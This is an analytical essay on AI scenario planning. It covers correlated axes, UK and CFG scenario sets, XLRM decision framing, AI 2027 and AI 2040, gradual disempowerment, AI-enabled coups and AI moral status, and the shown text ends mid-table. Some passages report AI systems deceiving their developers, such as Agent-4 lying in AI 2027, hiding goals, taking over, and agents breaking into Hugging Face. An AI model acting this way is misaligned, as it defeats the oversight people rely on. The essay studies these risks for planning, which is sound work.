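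An axis can also matter at one end of a second axis and hardly at all at the other end. For example, the Centre for Future Generations considers alignment less pressing without automated AI R&D, meaning that less depends on whether researchers solve it. This does not imply that they are more likely to solve it in one case than in the other.

### The main causal links

For its 2023 scenario set, the Government Office for Science asked workshop experts which outcomes fit together best and published their reasons. These reasons are judgements rather than measurements, but they show why people call a combination implausible.

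**The technical paradigm affects concentration because some methods cost more than others.** The experts expected high capability to go with controlled access, because the strongest systems would probably need a great deal of data and computing power, which large companies can afford. If scaling stopped working, they expected start-ups and open-source developers to catch up. A cheap new method would weaken the link between capability and controlled access, since capability could then grow without favouring the richest companies.

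**A faster takeoff makes any given lead more valuable.** If capability doubles every $D$ months, a developer that is $L$ months ahead has $2^{L/D}$ times its rival's capability. For a lead of three months,

$$2^{3/4} \approx 1.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{3/1} = 8$$

so the same lead is worth 1.7 times at a four-month doubling and 8 times at a one-month doubling. If capability means the length of task that AI can complete, and the leader's AI can do a 40-hour task, the rival's AI can manage about 24 hours in the slower case and only 5 in the faster one.

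The calculation assumes that the rival stays three months behind. The rival could fall further back if the leader's AI does more and more of the leader's research, or it could catch up by stealing the model. A fast takeoff therefore makes a unipolar outcome more likely but does not guarantee one.

**Capability affects adoption, though institutions can block it.** The Government Office for Science generally assumes in its 2026 scenarios that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. All three scenarios that score 3 or more for capability score 4 or 5 for adoption. The office accepts that adoption could stay low despite high capability if access were heavily restricted or if laws, organisations and culture hindered it, in which case fewer people might lose their jobs.

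Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this, but no scenario in the 2026 set represents it. In the 2023 set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combined high capability (scored 5) with low use (scored 2), partly because powerful open models had appeared suddenly and the public was nervous about them.

**Rivalry reduces safety effort.** A developer or government that fears losing a race has less time for testing and more reason to dismiss warnings. Rivalry changes how much work goes into safety, not how difficult alignment is. Accidents may also reduce rivalry by persuading competitors to cooperate. In "Augmented Growth", for example, earlier malfunctions and misuse lead to shared standards among allies.

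The experts' better argument is that developers work in many countries, so safety processes that only some countries adopt will leave gaps. They also observed in 2023 that there was little international cooperation and that AI had safety problems, and thought it plausible that the two were related. This argument is weak, because seeing both at one time cannot show that they are related.

**Openness makes some rules harder to enforce.** An authority can inspect a few companies, but it cannot supervise everyone who downloads a model. The 2023 report points out that rules for powerful open models may have to cover anyone who adapts or uses the models, as well as the original developer. But a limit on very large training runs could remain enforceable if only three companies can afford them, even if all three publish their models. Governments can also ban publication, so a correlation between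 open models and weak governance may be partly due to governance affecting openness.

These links are not always consistent. The experts paired high capability with controlled access, and controlled access with high cooperation. But they also paired high capability with low cooperation, because powerful AI could start an arms race. Suppose all three axes are evenly split and each of the first two pairings holds in 80 per cent of futures. Then one of capability and cooperation can be high while the other is low in at most $20 + 20 = 40$ per cent of futures. They are both high or both low in at least 60 per cent, which gives a correlation of at least 0.2, so the three links cannot all be strong.

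The link between two axes can also change direction along one of them. The experts associated both high and low capability with less safe AI. At high capability, they expected safety measures to lag behind, and at low capability, they worried about misuse of many different systems that are hard to regulate. If both effects are real, AI might be safest at moderate capability, and the overall correlation could be zero even though capability strongly affects safety.

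### When influences run in a circle

A consistency check asks whether two conditions can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis, a method that *Polyscene* (2026) attributes to Weimer-Jehle, also asks how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others. Analysts enter these judgements as scores in a matrix $C$. For a scenario $z$, which assigns one state $z_i$ to every factor $i$, the support for state $l$ of factor $j$ is the sum of the influences from all the other factors:

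$$\theta_{jl}(z) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{i z_i,\, jl}$$

A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its best-supported state. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes the standard procedure for inconsistent scenarios, which moves all the factors to their best-supported states at once and repeats this until the scenario stops changing or enters a cycle.

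In an invented example, states do little safety work while racing one another and much more when relations are calm. Too little safety work causes accidents, which frighten governments into calmer relations. The extra safety work then prevents accidents, so the fear fades and the race resumes.

| Current state | What changes | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Race, much safety work | Competition cuts safety work | Race, little safety work |
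| Race, little safety work | Accidents calm relations | Calm, little safety work |
| Calm, little safety work | Governments and developers invest in safety | Calm, much safety work |
| Calm, much safety work | Fear fades and rivalry returns | Race, much safety work |

All four combinations can occur, so a consistency check would keep them all. But each is a temporary stage of the same future. A ministry that planned for only one would be unprepared when the next began.

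The method requires analysts to supply many scores for which there may be little evidence, and changing a few of them can change which scenarios remain. For two or three axes, it may be enough to draw the arrows between them and look for loops.

### How the UK office reduced 32 combinations to five

In 2023, the Government Office for Science grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five axes. It admits that giving each axis only two extreme outcomes was unrealistic, but this limited the combinations to 32.

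The office then made 40 comparisons to test each outcome against every outcome on the other axes. It removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on these, and the office kept five that it considered sufficiently diverse and interesting. It restored detail only after this, which is why the finished scenarios have scores from 1 to 5.

The first stage removed 19 combinations as implausible. The vote then removed eight that had passed the plausibility test, so the final five are not a representative sample of plausible futures, and correlations among them are weak evidence about the world.

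Dependence between axes affects what readers can learn from a set of scenarios. The correlation between access and safety across the five scenarios is about −0.94. The two with open access score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three with controlled access score 4 or 5. A department whose plan failed in both open scenarios could not tell whether openness or unsafe AI caused the failure. In the 2026 set, the correlation between the corresponding axes is only about −0.18, although the office had also changed what both axes cover.

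### How CFG reduced 25 parameters to nine

The Centre for Future Generations tried to deal with dependence between parameters before combining them. It set aside those that were mainly causes ("upstream") or consequences ("downstream") of others. Its published tables list 22 of the original 25 parameters.

| Position | Parameters | Example of the Centre's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (10 listed) | Public backlash; perceived AI consciousness; the data wall; a global economic crisis; chip supply; crossed safety thresholds at AI companies; the 2024 US election; information security; disruption of chip supply through Taiwan; discontinuous takeoff | A recession would make scaling harder to fund, so automated AI R&D would be less likely this decade |
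| Core (9) | Economically useful agents; automated AI R&D; guardrails against misuse; scalable alignment; a narrow US lead; a clear front-runner; powerful open-weight models; US-China rivalry; a multilateral safety agreement | Each adds a distinct difference that could change a decision |
| Downstream (3 listed) | Quick AI uptake; job loss; decisive strategic advantage | Job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI is |

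Using a single axis for whether AI research becomes automated avoids counting the same uncertainty twice. Separate axes for chip supply, the data wall and automated R&D would produce many combinations that differ only in why research did or did not become automated.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Discontinuous takeoff means a developer goes from 50 per cent automated AI R&D to superintelligence in under a month. The Centre places it upstream because it would raise the chance of misalignment, but takeoff also depends on automated R&D, a core parameter. A parameter's position in the causal chain also doesn't determine how much it matters to a user. Job loss, for example, may matter most to a labour ministry.

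The nine core parameters also depend on one another. The Centre asked only that they be as independent as possible, and it describes several links between them in its reasons for choosing them. It expects open-weight models to limit how far one developer can pull ahead, misuse to affect the chance of an arms race or a treaty, and an arms race to encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

The Centre published four exclusions for the 512 combinations of these nine parameters. The exclusions involve separate groups of parameters, so multiplying the number of combinations left in each group gives the total that remain.

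| Group | What the exclusions remove, as printed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, alignment, rivalry | No automated R&D with no scalable alignment; no automated R&D with rivalry | 5 of 8 |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, agreement | A front-runner with a narrow US lead and no agreement | 7 of 8 |
| Open weights, guardrails | Powerful open-weight models with insufficient guardrails | 3 of 4 |
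| Economically useful agents | Nothing | 2 of 2 |

The total is

$$5 \times 7 \times 3 \times 2 = 210$$

or 41 per cent of the original 512. However, the printed notation disagrees with the explanation in two places.

For open weights, the Centre says it left out futures without large-scale misuse because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers. But its notation removes the combination of open weights and insufficient guardrails, in which misuse is more likely. Removing the combination of open weights and sufficient guardrails instead would also leave 210 futures, but 70 of them would be different. Neither version quite does what the Centre wants, because its guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, and people could misuse an open model even if every closed one were well protected.

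The other disagreement is the reversed US lead in the front-runner rule. The explanation puts the United States at least a year ahead of China. Following it would again leave 210 combinations, but it would remove every future in which an American developer is a year ahead of everyone and there is no agreement. If the Centre followed its explanations in both places, 90 of the 210 combinations would change, but the total would stay the same.

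The exclusions also make some outcomes more common in the list. Automated R&D is present in half of the 512 combinations but in 168 of the 210 that remain, or 80 per cent. Picking scenarios from the 210 with equal probability would therefore give automated R&D an 80 per cent chance, although the Centre never argued that it is that likely.

The list contains a spurious correlation. All 42 combinations without automated R&D have a method for scalable alignment, compared with half of the other 168. This is because combinations with neither were deleted on the grounds that the alignment axis is relevant only when R&D is automated. A reader could wrongly conclude that slow progress makes alignment easier to solve. Leaving alignment blank in those 42 combinations would avoid the problem.

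### Why five scenarios cannot separate six axes

Choosing a few scenarios creates links between axes even if the world has none. If each scenario is a point, any two lie on a line and any three lie in a plane. Five scenarios can vary in at most four independent directions, so six axes must be linked within any set of five.

In the Government Office for Science's 2026 set, four of the scores are enough to calculate the score for labour displacement:

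$$\text{displacement} = \frac{36 + 3 \times \text{capability} - 5 \times \text{security} + 7 \times \text{adoption} - 4 \times \text{cooperation}}{14}$$

For "Take-Off", with scores of 5, 1, 4 and 1, the formula gives $70/14 = 5$, which is the published score. It also matches the published scores for the other four scenarios, and a similar formula gives the score for distribution. With only five scenarios, any four axes that vary independently will determine all the others, so the formula isn't evidence about how labour markets work.

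The office separated displacement from adoption in 2026. The two scores can now differ, which makes the descriptions clearer, but their correlation across the scenario set is still about 0.73, which limits the benefit of separating them. Readers cannot use the set to see what happens when only displacement changes.

Separating six axes takes at least seven scenarios. Eight scenarios can make six two-valued axes uncorrelated, provided that all eight combinations are plausible. Few ministries would read eight long narratives, but they could add short variants to the existing ones. A labour ministry might ask what would happen in "Augmented Growth" if displacement rose from 2 to 4 and everything else stayed the same.

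### The dispute over the two-by-two matrix

The two-by-two matrix avoids this problem because each value of one axis appears with both values of the other. The axes are therefore uncorrelated within the set of scenarios, however closely they are linked in the world, and a planner can change one while holding the other fixed. The drawback is that the matrix gives an unlikely combination as much space as a likely one.

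*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) calls the matrix a very good technique, but says that consultants and organisations had come to use it by default for all their scenario work. It quotes Millett's description of the matrix as the "gold standard of corporate scenario generation".

Current guidance still encourages people to write a scenario for every combination. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, asks users to write a plausible narrative for each quadrant, and its example uses social cohesion and the pace of technological adoption as the axes. If rapid adoption tended to divide society, a scenario with rapid adoption and high cohesion would be harder to justify. A skilful writer could still make it as convincing as the other three, and readers wouldn't notice the difference.

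Roth et al. (2024) object to reducing a long list of uncertain factors to two, because this limits how the factors can interact and how the scenarios can relate to one another. They propose a design that can include any number of factors. This design can show more of the links between factors, but it brings back the large number of combinations that the two-factor matrix was attractive for avoiding.

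Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) raise another criticism in *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, based on two years of observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Axes are meant to help people with different views work within a common structure, but the futurists used them in three ways at once: as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation".

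When axes are linked, a quadrant may be implausible, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the axes. If they are a backbone that structures the finished set of scenarios, an implausible quadrant is a serious defect. If they are scaffolding, used only to develop the scenarios, the team can discard the quadrant along with the axes once it has three good stories. Colleagues who have not agreed on the purpose of the axes may mistake that disagreement for one about a particular quadrant.

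Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, stand between the method's critics and its defenders. They find that practitioners interpret the matrix in very different ways, even within the same tradition, and they set out the advantages and drawbacks of two interpretations, the "grid" and "frames" of their subtitle. They want scenario planners to choose deliberately between the two, and warn that the method is harder than it looks. They criticize the method in order to make it more rigorous.

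For AI, the matrix works best with two questions chosen partly because they are only weakly connected. Takeoff speed and concentration, for example, are connected closely enough that crossing them is likely to produce two convincing scenarios and two strained ones.

### When to keep an unlikely cell

A cell can be worth keeping even if its probability is low. Suppose that preparing for the future in an unmatched cell costs £2 million and would prevent £50 million of damage if that future occurred. At a correlation of 0.6, the cell has a 10 per cent chance, so the expected benefit is £5 million and the preparation is worthwhile. At 0.9, the chance is 2.5 per cent and the expected benefit is £1.25 million, which is less than the preparation costs. Nobody knows the correlations between AI axes well enough to tell these cases apart, so there is good reason to keep the cell until someone has looked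 at the costs.

Experts can also overestimate the link between two axes. Those at the UK workshops paired high capability with controlled access, but by 2026 capability had grown enormously and the best open models were only about four months behind closed ones. The experts were partly right, because the frontier was still mostly closed, but a scenario set without capable open models would have missed one of the main policy problems of 2026. The Government Office for Science had kept a scenario with such models, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", despite the experts' pairing.

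A graded consistency check makes it easier to keep such exceptions. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios of the far future, scored pairs of values from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. The researchers used a language model's arguments but made the final decisions themselves. They rejected the eight of 20 pairs that scored below 2, which treated low consistency the same as contradiction. Builders of AI scenarios could delete only the pairs scored 0 and label those scored 1 as unlikely, with a note on what would have to happen for them to occur.

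That note can be useful in itself if the unlikely future is a good one. For example, none of the UK's 2023 scenarios combines open access with safe AI. A government that wanted both would need to know what usually prevents that combination, such as users being able to remove safeguards, and whether research or regulation could change it.

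## Uncertainties and decisions on the same axis

A government can choose its AI regulations but not how hard AI is to align. Many scenario sets use both kinds of variable as axes. A minister who reads about one future with strict rules and another with light rules may then prepare for both as if the rules were outside the ministry's control, even though the ministry writes them.

### Levers and external uncertainties

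The XLRM scheme in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND book on long-term policy, separates decision variables from external uncertainties. A decision variable, or lever, is something the user of the scenarios can choose, while an external uncertainty is outside the user's control.

| Letter | Meaning | Examples for a government that regulates AI developers |
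|---|---|---|
| X | External uncertainties, which the user cannot control | How hard alignment is; whether rival states restrain their developers |
| L | Levers, the actions open to the user | Licences for frontier models; money for alignment research |
| R | Relationships, or how X and L together produce results | How long licensing delays AI, and how many dangerous systems it stops |
| M | Measures, by which the user judges the results | Deaths, economic growth, how widely power is shared |

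The scheme belongs to a method called robust decision-making. Analysts use a computer to test each action against a very large number of futures. They look for an action that does acceptably well in most of them, even if another would do better in the most likely future. They then look for the conditions under which that action fails. Those conditions are useful for building scenarios because they show the user what to watch for.

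### The same futures as stories and as a decision

Suppose a scenario builder crosses the difficulty of alignment with the strictness of rules.

| | **Alignment is easy** | **Alignment is hard** |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rules** | Safe AI arrives late, and patients wait years for medicines they could have had | Regulators stop dangerous systems while researchers look for better methods |
| **Light rules** | Safe AI arrives soon | Developers release systems that nobody can control |

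These four stories are reasonable, but they don't show a government which rules to adopt. If the government treats the rules as a lever, only two states of the world remain, and it can compare its two actions in each. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| Action | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 60 | 40 | 40 |
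| Light rules | 100 | −100 | 140 |

Regret is how much worse an action does than the best action for that state. If $p$ is the chance that alignment is hard, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{strict} = 60 - 20p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{light} = 100 - 200p$$

Strict rules are therefore better if $p$ is above about 22 per cent. A minister who puts it at 30 per cent should prefer strict rules (54 against 40), while one who puts it at 10 per cent should prefer light ones (80 against 58). A government unwilling to name a probability could compare the regrets instead, which favour strict rules.

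The table also shows the value of finding out. At 30 per cent, a government that learned the answer before choosing would average

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 40 = 82$$

That is 28 points more than it can expect from strict rules alone. It might therefore start with strict rules, fund research into how hard alignment is, and relax the rules if the findings are encouraging. The four stories don't include this option, because the rules in each are fixed from the start.

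The result depends on the payoffs. If light rules in a hard world scored −20 instead of −100, strict rules would be better only if the chance of a hard world were above 40 per cent. But the calculation lets two people who disagree see whether they differ about the odds or about how bad a failure would be.

The calculation also assumes that the rules do not affect the probability $p$. If the rules steered developers towards AI whose reasoning people can read, alignment might become easier, and the government would need a separate $p$ for each action.

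A workshop can separate actions from states of the world without using numbers. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations met in Washington in July 2026 to map two very different futures. They then worked backwards to identify actions worth taking that year whichever future occurred.

### Levers depend on the user

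The same question can be a lever for one user and an external uncertainty for another.

| Question | Who can choose | For whom it is external |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer publish the weights of its best model? | The developer, and any government able to stop it | A small state elsewhere |
| Does the United States license frontier AI? | Congress and the president | A British ministry or a Chinese developer |
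| May AI agents act without approval in British hospitals? | The UK health department | The company that sells the agents |
| How hard is alignment? | Nobody, except partly through the choice of AI design | Nearly everyone |

A developer can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of open release and decide whether to do it, but a small state does not make that decision. In the UK scenario "Open Frontier", Chinese systems have become the default in most of the world outside the United States and Europe, and countries that use them depend on China for their security. A small state in that future can still decide which models its public bodies buy and how well it protects its networks. It should test those choices under a range of conditions, including how openly models are released.

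Many cases fall between uncertainties and decisions. A small state might persuade a developer to delay a release, especially if several states ask together. It would be sensible to treat the release as external, count diplomacy as a lever, and make an honest estimate of how often diplomacy works.

### The UK government's absence from its own scenarios

The Government Office for Science applies this distinction in its scenarios, which leave out UK government policy interventions but vary cooperation among states. This division is right for most British departments because the UK government cannot decide whether the United States and China race each other, and a scenario that already included a British AI law would be a poor test of whether to pass one.

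The division is less clear in "Augmented Growth", where the UK is one of the allies that share safety standards. If the Foreign Office wanted to know whether joining such standards was worthwhile, the scenario would already assume an answer.

The exclusion is a bigger problem where public opinion would force the government to act. In "Slow Burn", there is considerable opposition to AI, and populist parties campaign against its use. This deters some organisations from adopting AI and discourages its use in health care, education and criminal justice. A real government facing those parties would probably respond, perhaps by banning certain uses or requiring human review. The Government Office for Science concedes that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, but it treats such intervention as out of scope.

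The scenarios therefore include the direct effect of distrust, which makes organisations hesitate to use AI, but not its indirect effect through Parliament. A department that relied on them could underestimate how suddenly adoption might fall. The scenarios may also overstate some harms, since no British minister responds to them. They are better read as descriptions of what the UK would face if its government did nothing new.

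XLRM can include the missing response by treating a predictable reaction by politicians as a relationship, for example "if AI causes a scandal in a hospital, Parliament requires a doctor's approval for every diagnosis". The health department's own proposals would remain levers. A law that Parliament passes in anger is an external event to an official in that department anyway.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

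*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate AI research. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide what to do about Agent-4, a system that may be working against its developers. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story then branches. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain replaces it with more transparent systems that people can control.

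By contrast, the two endings of CFG's Diplomacy scenario differ mostly in how difficult alignment turns out to be, which nobody in the story can choose. *AI 2027* branches on a decision, and readers may take the difference between its endings as the effect of that vote, although the writers also used a different method for each ending. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what was most plausible next. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the same starting point and asked what would most plausibly keep humans in control, so they knew the result before they wrote the steps.

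A fair comparison would also need a story in which the committee slows down and still fails, perhaps because the Chinese rival overtakes OpenBrain with a misaligned system. It might also include one in which the committee races and gets lucky. OpenBrain's chief executive also gave the committee a third option, which was to add safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

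Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, considers the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to exercises in hope if they are labeled as such. If he is right, a vote to slow down would improve humanity's chances by much less than the two endings suggest, though it could still be the better vote. *AI 2027* prefers the slowdown choice to the race choice, but does not endorse many of the other choices in either branch.

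The race ending is not a prediction that these particular events will happen, either. Every detailed story is improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AI develops perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. If another four details were each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all five at the higher figure would be only

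$$0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 8\%$$

For a British reader, the vote is an external event. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counted only releases outside the company as deployment. The British government therefore learns little until August 2027, when the White House gives close allies limited access to Agent-3, Agent-4's predecessor. By the time of the vote, that model is obsolete. British officials could still learn from the story, for instance that they should negotiate access to models that developers use internally.

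### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, the project's lead author, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario simply assumes the US government follows the group's advice. In the scenario, American politicians debate five plans, which he orders from fastest to slowest.

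| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China |
| B | Also slows China against its will, by means that range from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly, with research that everyone can inspect |
| S | Makes a deal with China to shut down development |

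These are decisions, like most of the strategies in MIRI's report. Putting them on one axis for speed would hide important differences. Plans B and A would be next to each other, even though Plan B could start a war and Plan A needs the rival's consent.

The United States can offer a deal, but China decides whether to accept it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that the scenario assumes America acts wisely while every other country behaves as it naturally would. The group behind the scenario therefore had to argue that China would agree. It expects China to share American worries about the speed of AI, the disruption to society and the risk to human survival. China is also losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie.

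Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a company blog post, also separates the recommendation to carry out the plan from the prediction of what would follow. A critic can therefore fairly object that no American president would adopt Plan A, but to show that the plan would fail if adopted, they would have to dispute its predicted effects. For example, the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors found only 90 per cent, the project would have almost seven times as many chips.

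If the deal collapses, the world might by then have 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times faster, so 100 times would make it about nine times faster. If getting from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it would then take about six weeks. A broken deal could be more dangerous than no deal, which is why the plan includes ways for each side to destroy the other's new data centres.

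The group calls this kind of exercise "scenario scrutiny". It holds that many plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out in detail how they would unfold. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about one part of the plan because of the exercise. He now thinks serious American regulation should come before the deal with China, since a working domestic system would make the deal more likely. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that the scenario omits the option of the US government taking over the AI companies.

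One detailed story can reveal such gaps, but it tests the plan against only one set of external conditions. Kokotajlo himself expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes. A president who shared that view would want to see the same plan tested against a 2028 deadline, which might leave no time to build the inspection system.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
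|---|---|---|---|
| **Question behind it** | What is most likely to happen next? | What would most plausibly keep humans in control? | What would happen if the United States took the group's advice? |
| **American decisions** | Predicted | Picked to fit a good outcome | Recommended |
| **Common misreading** | "All this will happen in 2027" | "This is what the group wants" | "This is what the group expects" |
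| **Useful question for a reader** | Which step is the least likely? | Which steps need luck? | What if other countries, or alignment, prove more difficult? |

### Reasons to mix decisions and uncertainties

There is a reasonable case for showing decisions and uncertainties together. People who read only about external events may conclude that nothing they do matters, whereas a story that depends on a 6–4 vote shows that one person on the winning side could have tied it by switching sides. A recommended future can also be useful before anyone is ready to adopt it. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever already has a plausible plan. It also proposes using Plan A as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome.

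Such scenarios reach powerful people. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that millions have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after *AI 2040* came out, 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, so the petition does not show that the scenario persuaded them.

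Influence creates a problem for scenarios that aim at accuracy. Suppose that without any warning, the chance of a race would be 80 per cent, and that officials respond to a published forecast of $q$ by reducing the chance to

$$0.8 - 0.3q$$

If the writers publish 80 per cent, the chance falls to 56 per cent, and their forecast is wrong because people believed it. Only a forecast of about 62 per cent would match the chance that results from publishing it. Nobody knows the real formula, so if no race happened, that would be weak evidence that the writers had misjudged the danger.

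Publication can also have the opposite effect. An official who reads that China is two months behind may decide that the United States has no time for caution. Writers who want to influence a decision should therefore describe the alternatives in as much detail as the race, and say which events they predict and which they recommend.

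## Futures that the usual axes leave out

A scenario set can leave out a future in three ways. It may have no axis that describes that future. Its builders may have assumed the same answer to a question in every scenario without telling readers. Or the axes can describe the future, but the builders removed its combination of values. The remedies are to add an axis, vary the assumption or restore the combination.

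### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They argue that these institutions serve people today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, that need disappears. People also become less able to steer the institutions, since a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI.

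Suppose a scenario builder crosses takeoff speed with whether alignment works. Gradual disempowerment could then unfold like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs.
2. Wages make up less and less of national income, so people's spending has less effect on what the economy produces.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from the profits of AI companies. They have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, much like states that live on oil revenue.
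4. AI takes over much of policing and defence, which removes officers who might have refused an order and makes it easier to stop protests early.
5. AI companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for further automation.

Capability never jumps and each AI system does what its owner asks, so the whole process fits in the cell for slow takeoff and successful alignment, which many readers would consider the safest of the four. A future in which people use aligned AI to live well and stay in charge belongs in the same cell.

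A scenario builder could widen "alignment" to cover economies and governments, as Kulveit and colleagues do. Gradual disempowerment would then share a failed-alignment cell with futures in which AI hides its goals. But these problems need different remedies, since a tool that detects deception inside an AI model would not help citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes. A delegation axis comes closer to capturing gradual disempowerment, but human officials could still approve every decision in a state that no longer depends on the public.

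Ordinary economic statistics could also miss the change. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of economic output. If its share fell to 20 per cent while the economy grew fivefold, consumers would buy

$$\frac{5 \times 0.20}{0.70} \approx 1.4$$

times as much as before, yet most of the economy would no longer respond to what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

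*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) can include gradual loss of control because it classifies risks by features such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or many cause it. But its example ends with people who have lost their jobs and cannot afford to survive. A ministry that watched only for poverty would miss relative disempowerment that occurs without it.

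Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of human influence, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular content people still create. One axis could be whether people will still make most major decisions at the largest companies in December 2035. Human influence over culture and the state would need separate measures.

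In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance. He says the harms in them reinforce each other while nothing counteracts them. He expects a less orderly future, in which movements form for and against AI and countries take different paths. He adds that the expectation of extremely powerful AI could itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

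This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether markets, states and culture could keep each other in check. They worry that the checks could backfire, for example if a government supports people whom AI has put out of work, and those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Still, nobody knows how strong resistance would be, which is a good reason to vary it in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, but not to leave those scenarios out.

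In its notes on how the "Transformation Economy" scenario might develop by 2040, the UK Government Office for Science says people will probably become increasingly disempowered even if AI systems remain secure. The scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security, and no other axis measures this loss of influence.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

Successful alignment could also help a small group of people seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and start using it for their own ends. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, and any of them could refuse or warn someone. Suppose each recruit has a 95 per cent chance of joining and keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chances of successfully recruiting 50 people and 5 people are

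$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{5} \approx 77\%$$

so a plot becomes much easier if AI can replace most of the conspirators.

Leaders who already hold office could do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators need supporters, who can abandon them. A dictator with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would need far fewer human supporters.

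A future in which a few actors have powerful AI that obeys them would score high on a control axis. A concentration axis would show how few actors have it, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not mean catastrophe. The outcome also depends on whether others can hold those actors to account and challenge their decisions.

Two futures might each have one leading company with obedient AI. In one, independent auditors can read every instruction to the company's unreleased systems. In the other, the chief executive can give those systems secret instructions. Both futures get the same scores for control and concentration, but the second is far more vulnerable to a coup. Scenario builders could add an axis for whether one person at a frontier developer can secretly direct its best system. MIRI's report lists a seizure of power among the ways a US national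 project could fail, but its four scenarios do not vary the safeguard against secret instructions.

A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup by people would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. The conspirators would have to trust their AI with enormous power, and they would have few people to keep it under control. If this is right, auditing access to internal systems would help against both dangers.

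### The moral status of AI systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on alignment. They list other challenges, including new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. None of the twelve scenario sets has an axis for that last question.

The parameter list in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes "perceived AI consciousness", which is "yes" if at least half of Americans perceive AI systems as conscious. CFG left this out of its core parameters because it thought such beliefs would mostly affect a safety treaty. The UK set covers the subject in half a sentence of "Take-Off", where some people argue for AI rights.

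Pollsters can measure whether people believe AI is conscious, but nobody knows how to establish whether it is. An AI system's own statements are poor evidence. Customers may want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers may find it convenient to train AI to deny having any. The belief and the fact could therefore come apart:

| | **AI systems have experiences that matter morally** | **AI systems have no such experiences** |
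|---|---|---|
| **The law protects AI systems** | People accept limits on how they use AI for the sake of other beings | People give up useful work or safety measures to protect machines that cannot suffer |
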